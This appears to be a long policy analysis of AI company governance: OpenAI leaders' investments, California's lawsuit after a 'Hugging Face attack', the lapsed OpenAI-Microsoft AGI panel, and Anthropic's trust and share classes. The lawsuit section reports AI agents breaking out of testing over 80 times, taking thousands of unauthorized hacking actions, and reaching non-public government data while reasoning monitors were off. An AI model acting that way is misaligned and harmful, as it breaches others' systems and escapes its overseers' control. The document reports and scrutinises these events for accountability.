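Some of the documents OpenAI had to hand over before the trial described its leaders' investments in companies that do business with it. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, lists several. Brockman, Altman and D'Angelo each had a personal stake in Cerebras, the chipmaker with the $20 billion contract. Altman holds about $1.7 billion of Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an AI company that OpenAI lists as a partner. In total, Altman has more than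 $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

These facts don't establish what the critics call a pattern of self-dealing. That would require evidence that Altman influenced a contract from which he stood to gain, or that OpenAI paid too much. OpenAI may have kept him out of those decisions, but outsiders can't tell, because it hasn't published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. Not For Private Gain also found no public confirmation that the PBC had set up the independent audit, compensation and nominating committees that the restructuring agreements require. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

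These interests matter in court because section 365 of Delaware's corporation law protects directors' balancing decisions only when the directors have no conflict of interest. A stockholder who could show that directors personally gained from the Cerebras contract would have a much better chance of winning than one who just thought OpenAI should have spent the money on safety. The case would still be difficult if enough directors without a stake had approved the contract knowing about the others' shares.

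The conflicts could also affect safety decisions. A large shareholder in a chipmaker gains when OpenAI buys more chips sooner, and a long pause in training would probably reduce or postpone those purchases. The safety-only clause forbids directors to consider such gains, but no one can easily prove what a director was thinking, and a director may not notice the influence.

The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinize Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. The commission protects investors. It could require OpenAI to disclose a conflict of interest to people buying its stock, which would also inform everyone else, but it has no role in enforcing OpenAI's mission.

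### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

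Bonta also alleges that the attack was one of many incidents. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state says that in one case, in June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites.

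The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it tested its models. It also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The deception claim looks easier to prove. According to Bonta, OpenAI had assured the public that it supervised its tests constantly, and the company has since admitted that its monitors for models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack. The nuisance claim depends much more on harm that hasn't happened yet, because the state argues that the potential harm to anyone with an internet-connected system outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

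California wants court orders, restitution, any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of the more than 17,000 actions the agents took in the Hugging Face attack, each would owe over $42 million. If it counted a million misled customers, each would owe $2.5 billion.

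The court orders could matter more than the money. The state's suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order would cover research models long before release, when the SSC's authority is least clear.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations'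 systems, which supports his point about the industry, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. But other companies' failures don't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

Suing the Foundation is awkward for an attorney general whose job includes protecting charitable assets, because any penalty would come out of money meant for the Foundation's mission. But the Foundation's board supplies the SSC's members, and making the Foundation a defendant should help the state find out what those members knew about the earlier break-outs.

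### Why California did not sue for breach of the memorandum

The state's two claims are for unfair competition and nuisance, not breach of the memorandum. The complaint's caption cites only the statutes for those claims, and its introduction doesn't mention the memorandum. Bonta could have brought the same kind of case against an AI company that had never been a charity. He may still use the memorandum as evidence of what OpenAI promised, or add a contract claim later.

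One likely reason is that the memorandum specifies no penalty, while the Unfair Competition Law sets one for each violation. To show a breach of the safety-only clause, California would also need evidence that OpenAI's directors had considered money when they decided a safety issue. On-call staff, not directors, advised on 27 June that the hacking test didn't need to stop. A company can test its models recklessly without its directors ever weighing safety against profit, if nobody brings them the question.

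To keep the state informed, the memorandum also requires the leaders of the Foundation and the PBC to meet regularly with the attorney general's office. Yet Bonta says he had to use subpoenas, and that OpenAI answered them with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to. If Bonta's description is accurate, the meetings gave him much less than he needed to judge whether the PBC was putting safety first.

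Other governments are also relying on general law. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic as part of a consumer-protection investigation. So far, officials have put more legal pressure on OpenAI over possible harm or deception than over its public mission.

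### The annual mission report

The PBC's first annual report on its progress toward the mission was due around late October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by early September, when Not For Private Gain assessed the company's compliance, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

The coalition's assessment shows why the report matters. The coalition reviewed 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements and could mark only five as "compliant". It marked another eight as "presumed compliant", usually because it had found no sign of a breach. For instance, it had no way to check whether directors who serve on both boards had taken their annual training, or whether OpenAI's leaders were meeting the attorneys general as promised.

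Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain when the SSC learned of the break-outs before the Hugging Face attack and what it did about them. It also asks OpenAI to state how many people and how much money support the committee, in figures that can be compared from year to year. The coalition also wants to know when the directors' duties to the Foundation have conflicted with their duties to the PBC, what they decided, and whether the Foundation has its own lawyers.

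However, OpenAI committed only to demonstrating progress toward the mission, and it could try to do that with a report on medical research, free ChatGPT accounts and charitable grants. The coalition expects the grants to feature prominently. A report that did not mention the SSC would be disappointing, but California would have trouble proving that OpenAI had broken the agreement.

### What the memorandum could achieve in court

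If California sued over the memorandum, the case would go to a court in San Francisco. Courts usually compensate the victim of a broken contract for its losses, but the state loses no measurable sum when OpenAI fails to publish a report or appoint a director. Bonta would therefore probably ask for an order to comply. The memorandum could lead to fines only if the state won that order and OpenAI then disobeyed it.

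Enforcement in court would work well for promises that are specific and easy to check. A judge can order OpenAI to publish a report by a certain date, keep its headquarters in California or give the state a copy of the SSC's contract. OpenAI also has good reason to keep such promises without a lawsuit, and the Foundation kept one when it appointed Christiano before the deadline.

The safety-only clause would be much harder to enforce. For example, OpenAI's directors might reject the three-month delay that would cost $2 billion because the lost revenue would hurt the company's stock-market listing. Even if the minutes recorded this reason, making the breach about as clear as it could be, Bonta would first have to find out, and OpenAI's leaders are unlikely to volunteer it at one of their regular meetings. By the time he obtained the minutes, the model would probably be on sale. A judge could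 order the directors to decide again without considering revenue, but they might still keep the model on sale, believing that staying ahead of less careful rivals served the mission.

Bonta could also threaten to challenge the conversion itself. He agreed not to oppose it on the condition that OpenAI kept its promises, so he could argue that a serious breach released him from that agreement. OpenAI would have much more to fear from such a challenge than from an order to publish a report. But a judge would hesitate to undo the conversion after investors had paid billions of dollars for shares in the new company, and a stock market listing would weaken the threat further, because thousands of members of the public would then own shares.

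## The panel that was to verify artificial general intelligence

When OpenAI converted into a PBC on 28 October 2025, it announced that a panel of independent experts would check any claim it made to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Confirmation by the panel would have ended Microsoft's right to a share of OpenAI's revenue. Six months later, the companies changed their contract so that those payments no longer depended on AGI. By then, neither company had publicly named any members of the panel.

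### The clause the panel inherited

OpenAI's founders had meant AGI to benefit everyone rather than one commercial partner. In July 2019, the year it took Microsoft's first investment, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI reached AGI. The clause ending those rights had a public purpose at first, because it left the nonprofit to decide what happened to AGI.

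The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, in The Verge's trial coverage. OpenAI's Charter has used almost the same words since 2018. This definition works well enough as an aspiration but badly as a contract term, because someone would have to decide whether "most" work means most occupations, most hours or most wages, and whether a system counts if it can do 60% of every job but no job from start to finish.

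A later agreement reportedly used a financial test instead. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on a 2023 agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft had not disclosed. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

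The profit test made sense as protection for an investor, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could pay its early backers everything their profit caps allowed. But it was a poor measure of what an AI system can do. A company might earn $100 billion by selling advertisements next to a mediocre chatbot, while a system that outperformed people at most jobs might earn much less if rivals with similar systems drove prices down. The test also depended on the *ability* to generate profits, so applying it required a forecast, which the two companies could easily have disagreed about.

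### What a finding would have changed

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* says OpenAI could do so almost arbitrarily. That is probably too strong if the $100 billion test was in force, but Microsoft still had good reason to want someone else to check. Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI needed its consent to convert. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it didn't convert by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

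The new agreement, as OpenAI (2025) described it, set these terms:

| Right or payment | If the panel verified AGI | If it never did |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Continues through 2032, including models built after AGI | Continues through 2032 |
| Exclusive license, and exclusive sale of OpenAI's models to software developers through Microsoft's Azure cloud | Ends | No separate end date announced |
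| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods | Ends | Ends after 2030 |
| Revenue sharing | Ends, with payments spread over a longer period | No end date announced |

"Research" meant the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, including models intended only for internal use. Microsoft could keep using the architecture and weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of other models, which did not count as research. A finding of artificial general intelligence would therefore have ended Microsoft's access to the methods OpenAI was using to build its next systems, but not to the systems OpenAI was selling.

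The first row of the table matters most for the public. Microsoft would not get AGI under the 2019 arrangement, but under the 2025 one it would, "with appropriate safety guardrails". In its announcement, OpenAI did not explain who would judge those guardrails or give the panel a role in judging them. The companies therefore brought in independent experts to verify AGI just when they removed the main public consequence of reaching it.

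The remaining stakes in the panel's decision were mostly financial. Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, or $2 billion of every $10 billion, according to *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*, which relied on people familiar with the terms. A finding that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence would have let it keep that share of later revenue. As a 27% stockholder, Microsoft would have recovered at most about $540 million of each $2 billion through the value of its shares.

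OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to want an early finding, which would also have let it sell through other clouds, while Microsoft had a strong reason to want a late one. By May 2026, Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship, according to Nadella's testimony in Musk's lawsuit (Quartz, 2026).

Microsoft did have one small incentive to favor a declaration. It could now pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. A declaration would have lifted those limits, but they were much higher than anything leading developers were using at the time, so lifting them was worth much less to Microsoft than 20% of OpenAI's revenue.

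Only OpenAI could start the process. The panel would verify a declaration "once AGI is declared by OpenAI", so it couldn't open an inquiry even if its members were worried about a model, or if Microsoft or a government asked for one. If OpenAI had built AGI but not declared it, perhaps to avoid regulators' attention, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

### What the companies disclosed about the panel

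Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose who would serve on the panel or how they would choose its members, according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the two companies planned to appoint the panel themselves. They published no standard of proof, voting rule or appeals procedure, and did not explain whether or how soon OpenAI could try again after a rejection. Microsoft's stock-market filing of 29 October attached the blog post about the deal but not the contract (Microsoft, 2025).

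In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had met it remained the same (OpenAI 2026), but they published neither. The expertise the panel needed depended on the definition. A panel applying the Charter's words would need computer scientists and labor economists, whereas one applying the $100 billion test would need people who can forecast profits. TechRadar hoped that the deal would turn AGI from a buzzword into a formal, technical milestone, but it may have done so only for the few people who could read the contract.

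The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision. This is weaker than it sounds as a criticism of the panel's fairness between OpenAI and Microsoft. Businesses often settle disputes before experts they choose together. This can work because each side has an interest in stopping the other from packing the panel, but nobody in that arrangement has an interest in protecting outsiders.

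There is no public evidence that the companies ever appointed anyone to the panel. They may have planned to pick the members only after OpenAI made a declaration, so this doesn't prove bad faith. But any dispute over who was independent enough to serve would then have begun when billions of dollars already depended on the answer.

### The April 2026 agreement

The clause ended because of a disagreement about cloud computing. The Information reported that OpenAI wanted to offer its products through Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft worried this would violate their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes personally.

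Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI 20% of its own sales of OpenAI's models. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to an undisclosed total. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

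Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead. *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, went further and said there was no longer an independent panel or any formal obligation for OpenAI to announce AGI. OpenAI's announcement, however, does not use the term AGI or mention the panel.

The new terms leave the panel with very little to decide. Exclusivity has already ended, the revenue share now has a final date and a cap, and the license to models and products still runs to 2032. But the announcement doesn't cover research methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft would lose access to those after 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. If that term survived the April revision, the panel's only remaining job would be to decide whether Microsoft lost that access early.

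The best evidence that it did not survive is a remark by Greg Brockman at a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. The remark is weaker evidence than the contract itself would be, but Brockman is well placed to know, and his answer rules out even a trigger that covers only research. The panel almost certainly has no function left.

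OpenAI gave up a potentially valuable way to end the revenue share early. If it had declared AGI when it launched Astra and a panel had quickly agreed, the revenue share would have ended under the old terms more than four years before the new date. Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, described OpenAI as releasing Microsoft from the clause. In return, OpenAI got the cap and immediate access to Amazon's customers, neither of which depended on a panel's agreement. Because the size of the cap is secret, outsiders can't tell which company got the better deal.

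Brockman closed the September briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Tech Trenches points out that this was 129 days after the April agreement, and that OpenAI had not shown how Astra met the Charter's definition. Amazon explains the April agreement better than a plan to use the word in September does, although the timing is suggestive. The agreement did make using the word less risky, since under the October terms a statement like Brockman's could have started a dispute with Microsoft. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that AGI had become a marketing term, and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it as one.

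### Why it would have been a poor safety panel

If the October terms had still applied and OpenAI had formally declared that Astra was AGI, the experts would have found the evidence hard to interpret. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning between moves. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. Tech Trenches adds that OpenAI's launch materials left out the company's results on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations.

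OpenAI would have argued for the 99.9% score and Microsoft for the 41.4%. The outcome might have depended on unpublished rules, such as which company had to prove its case. Under the $100 billion test, none of these scores would have settled the question.

The panel also needed a clear moment at which AGI arrived, and there may not be one. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all." He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. The parties to a contract can get around this by choosing an arbitrary date, as in the April agreement, but a safety body can't, because it needs to know what a particular model could do to people.

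The panel was to decide whether a system was AGI, not whether it was dangerous. OpenAI had already classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. The experts could still have ruled, correctly, that Astra was not AGI because it could not yet do most people's jobs, even though it could break into well-defended computer systems. If they had ruled that it was AGI, nothing in the announced terms would have delayed the release. OpenAI would have kept more of its revenue, so the clause, if anything, rewarded it for reaching AGI sooner.

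To protect the public, the panel would have needed the power to examine a model before the company made any claim about it, a published test of danger, and findings that affected the model's release. Most importantly, someone other than the two companies would have needed the right to keep the panel in existence. A change to a commercial partnership is not clearly among the six actions that require the OpenAI Foundation's written approval or the four that require notice to California's attorney general. Bonta had made the Safety and Security Committee part of his own agreement with OpenAI, but he had much less reason to fight for a panel that would only have settled how OpenAI and Microsoft divided their money and technology.

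## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and founder share

Anthropic's founders set it up as a PBC in 2021, so it did not have to negotiate a conversion, as OpenAI did for a year with two attorneys general and Microsoft. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) rather than a charity above it. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and have had the right to elect some of its directors since 2023.

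When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, seven of its co-founders gained a special share that carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. The trust can fill three of the seven board seats on its own. It can fill a fourth only with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

### How the trust works

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so in the meantime the company had lawyers and scholars look for weaknesses in the design. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said it thought the PBC form was not enough, because the law lets a PBC's directors weigh the public's interests but lets only stockholders elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder" by issuing a new class of shares, Class T,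 to the trust.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Such a trust has a goal but no beneficiaries, the people for whom an ordinary trust manages property and who can sue the trustees if they do it badly. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of those it affects. They must therefore balance these aims themselves, whereas the directors of the OpenAI Foundation serve only a mission.

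A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to hold the trustees to its purpose. The trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. These parties would lose money if the trustees were too cautious. Morley and colleagues mention nobody who could sue on the public's behalf if the trustees were too lax.

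The trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and trustees now elect their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their advice, but they don't have to follow that advice.

The trustees may request any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. It must also notify the trust before taking certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. If the trustees disagreed with such an action, they could object or start replacing directors, but they couldn't block it.

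The trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024, according to a TIME report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post from the newsletter AI Lab Watch. Anthropic phased in this power because it reasoned that a young company runs best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more as the company's effects on society grow. The delay also gave Anthropic time to fix problems in the trust's experimental design.

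### Trustees and directors since 2023

The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. By October 2025, Matheny and Christiano had left. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, had joined by then.

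Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined on 21 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Cuéllar had left by then, and Stubbs filled one of two empty seats, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

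Nine people have served as trustees in three years, and only Shah has served throughout. When Anthropic filed for its listing, the trust had four members and a vacancy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise. But Christiano was the only one of the original five known mainly for research on keeping AI systems under control, and none of the present four has that background. They come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The present members' expertise may be enough for choosing directors, which calls for judgment about people, but it is less suited to the trust's other job of advising Anthropic on the risks of AI.

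The trust's first known choice for the board, in May 2024, was Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent. A year later it appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. Shah cited his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025).

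Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board in February 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) could not confirm whether the trust or the stockholders had elected him. In April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The board already included Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investor, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, according to Asia Today's *클로드 개발사 앤트로픽, 제약사 노바티스 CEO 이사 선임…AI·건강 시너지*. Stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit* reported that one of the seven seats was vacant by September.

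The trust has mostly picked people who have run large companies. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan at least has relevant experience, having worked in an industry where a regulator can stop a company from selling its product.

### Five classes of stock

Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each in the public offering, according to Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*. Those were Class A shares, one of five classes with very different rights:

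| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which belongs to seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes, same as Class A |
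| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

Anthropic's Class N stock has no votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N stock, which gives the Foundation control of the PBC. Anthropic's Class N shares generally convert to Class A when a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon can't vote its Class N shares, but an unaffiliated buyer who bought them from Amazon generally could. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds roughly 847 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

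Libnanews' *Anthropic*, citing the final prospectus, explains that the charter resets the number of Class F votes for each vote so that they make up 50.1% of the total. Founders who control a company through special shares usually have a fixed number of votes per share, so they lose voting power when the company issues more stock or when they sell. If the other shares carry V votes, Class F carries V × 0.501 ÷ 0.499. With 10 billion Class A votes outstanding, Class F would have about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issued another 2 billion Class A shares, Class F would rise to about 12.05 billion.

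Each of the seven members of Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority usually decides, though some decisions need more. Dario Amodei therefore can't control the company's general vote alone, but any four founders can. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. If the founders can't reach a majority, Founder LLC generally must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders.

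The founders' voting power also hardly depends on their wealth. By Lichtenberg's account, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over Class F. The seven have pledged to give away 80%. That would give them less to gain personally from a rushed release, which is good for safety. They could also keep control of the company long after most of the financial consequences had passed to other people.

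Class F can end if too few founders remain. Under the final prospectus, the process starts when Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible members for 90 consecutive days. A founder has to keep a minimum number of shares to count, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The dissolution of Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

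The Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust would keep its appointment rights as long as Class T remained in place. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win more than one election to replace most of the board.

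### Counting the votes on the board

Anthropic describes the trust as generally able to elect and remove a majority of the board. That is accurate only with a qualification, which an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News sets out:

| Seats | Who fills them | Who can stop the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| Three | Stockholders in a general vote | Founder LLC, with 50.1% |
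| The seventh | The trust nominates | The board's nominating committee, which must consent |

The nominating committee must also consent before anyone can remove the seventh director. The founders are likely to control this committee, and Daniela Amodei is on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, which would exclude her, but it exempts a "controlled company", where one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust formally elects a majority, so a founder can sit on the committee that can refuse the trust's fourth choice of director.

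If the trust's three directors and the stockholders' three disagreed, the seventh would decide. Neither side can fill that seat alone, which may favor someone both sides trust. But if they can't agree on anyone, the seat stays empty and a disputed motion fails three to three. Deadlock helps Anthropic's founders because they already run the company.

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said the trust had been "watered down" but that Anthropic's governance had not fundamentally changed, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). He may be right about ordinary years, when the trustees and the founders largely agree, but the change matters much more in a serious dispute because the trust no longer has sole control of the deciding vote.

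Directors don't have to vote with whoever elected them, and all seven owe the same legal duties to the company. Hastings might side with Dario Amodei, and an investor's representative might side with the trust. The scenarios below assume that each of the two groups votes as a bloc, which is when the rules matter most.

### The trust wants a new chief executive

Anthropic's trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei, even if he wants to release a model they think is dangerous and they decide the company needs someone else in charge. A spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president "or any other employee of Anthropic" (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no direct power of dismissal in the listing prospectus either.

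The trustees would have to act through the board. They could replace any of their three directors who disagreed, which would give them three reliable votes. They would need to get a fourth from the seventh director or one of the three whom the stockholders elect. They could replace the seventh director with someone more sympathetic only if the nominating committee agreed. If Amodei stayed out of a vote on his own job, the other six could still split three to three, and he would keep it.

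Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with management have to go to the trouble of removing directors and "may not be able to remove a majority."

If the trustees found a fourth vote, the founders' ability to reverse the decision would depend on who cast it. If it was a director elected by the stockholders, the founders could use Class F to replace that director with someone who might vote to undo the dismissal. If it was the seventh director, Class F wouldn't help, because it carries no vote on that seat or the trust's other three. The founders could also appeal to the staff, as Altman's supporters did at OpenAI, or try to strip the trust of its powers. The trust's legal position is in one respect worse than that of OpenAI's old board, which needed only its own four votes to fire Altman. After a dismissal, the trust would face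 the same practical problem as that board in making the decision last.

### Outside shareholders want faster growth

If investors thought Anthropic was too cautious, a fund could buy Class A shares and campaign for directors who would release models sooner. The campaign would fail as long as four founders opposed it. Even if every other stockholder backed the fund, it would have at most 49.9% of the vote, and the founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, based on holdings listed by Financial Express. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

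UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told investors its structure could hinder an unwanted merger, a tender offer or an attempt to remove directors.

Investors would have their best chance of winning a vote if the founders split evenly. Seven founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no, so a deadlock would require an abstention or a departure that left an even number voting. Founder LLC would then generally divide its votes as the Class A holders had divided theirs, so the side with most of their votes would win overall.

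Shareholders can also sell. A falling share price hurts employees paid partly in stock and makes raising money more expensive. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within days of the listing, according to Mint, which cites a Financial Times analysis suggesting that a weak price might not change management's priorities much. The company reportedly had $250 billion to spend, so it could ignore the market for some time, though perhaps not its suppliers. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a company with bills that large needs its revenue to grow whatever its stockholders want.

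The structure therefore protects Anthropic well from impatient investors, but it offers much less protection if the founders want to move faster. Management makes most launch decisions, and the trust's three directors would need a fourth vote to overrule it.

### The founders want to weaken the trust

The rules for changing the trust without its consent have changed. In 2023 Anthropic said only that "sufficiently large supermajorities of the stockholders" could do it. According to Longterm Wiki, the company's charter before the listing provided two ways to do it from November 2025, a year after the trust had gained the right to elect a majority of the board. One required 85% of the voting power, and the other required several approvals, including that of 75% of the founders' voting common stock. Reports that gave 85% as the only threshold were therefore incomplete even at the time.

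Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that, under the new arrangement introduced with the listing, the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. That fits the purpose of Class E stock, which gives employees votes on "certain limited matters". In September, stol.it had already reported that Anthropic planned an employee share class that would cast the deciding vote on certain questions.

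So an override now appears to take two groups:

- the founders, who vote through Founder LLC, where four of the seven are normally enough but some decisions need more
- the employees, who vote their Class E shares

The cover of Anthropic's registration statement does not include the percentage of employees who would have to agree, and Libnanews mentions only that Class T has its own conditions for amendment. It would be a mistake to assume that the old 85% still applies.

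Under the arrangement Mowshowitz describes, the founders need to persuade only people who work for them. If an override today instead required the old figure of 85% of all votes, and Class F counted toward the total, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points. That is about 70% of the Class A vote, so they would have to win over many outside investors.

Investors held the override that Fried and Reiter praised in May 2026. If the founders and employees now hold it, the trustees have less reason to worry about angering investors and more about angering founders such as Dario Amodei.

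The employees' vote could still be a real obstacle. Many people joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, and founders who wanted to remove the trust would have to justify doing so to them. But in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed the chief executive against the board, at a time when many of them hoped to sell shares. Anthropic's employees also own stock, and its managers decide who is hired and who leaves.

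The founders could also weaken the trust without a vote. They could use the nominating committee to reject one candidate after another for the seventh seat, or lobby the trustees to choose agreeable successors. Anthropic could interpret requests for information narrowly. Each of these tactics would be easier to deny than an open attempt to abolish the trust, and so probably more tempting.

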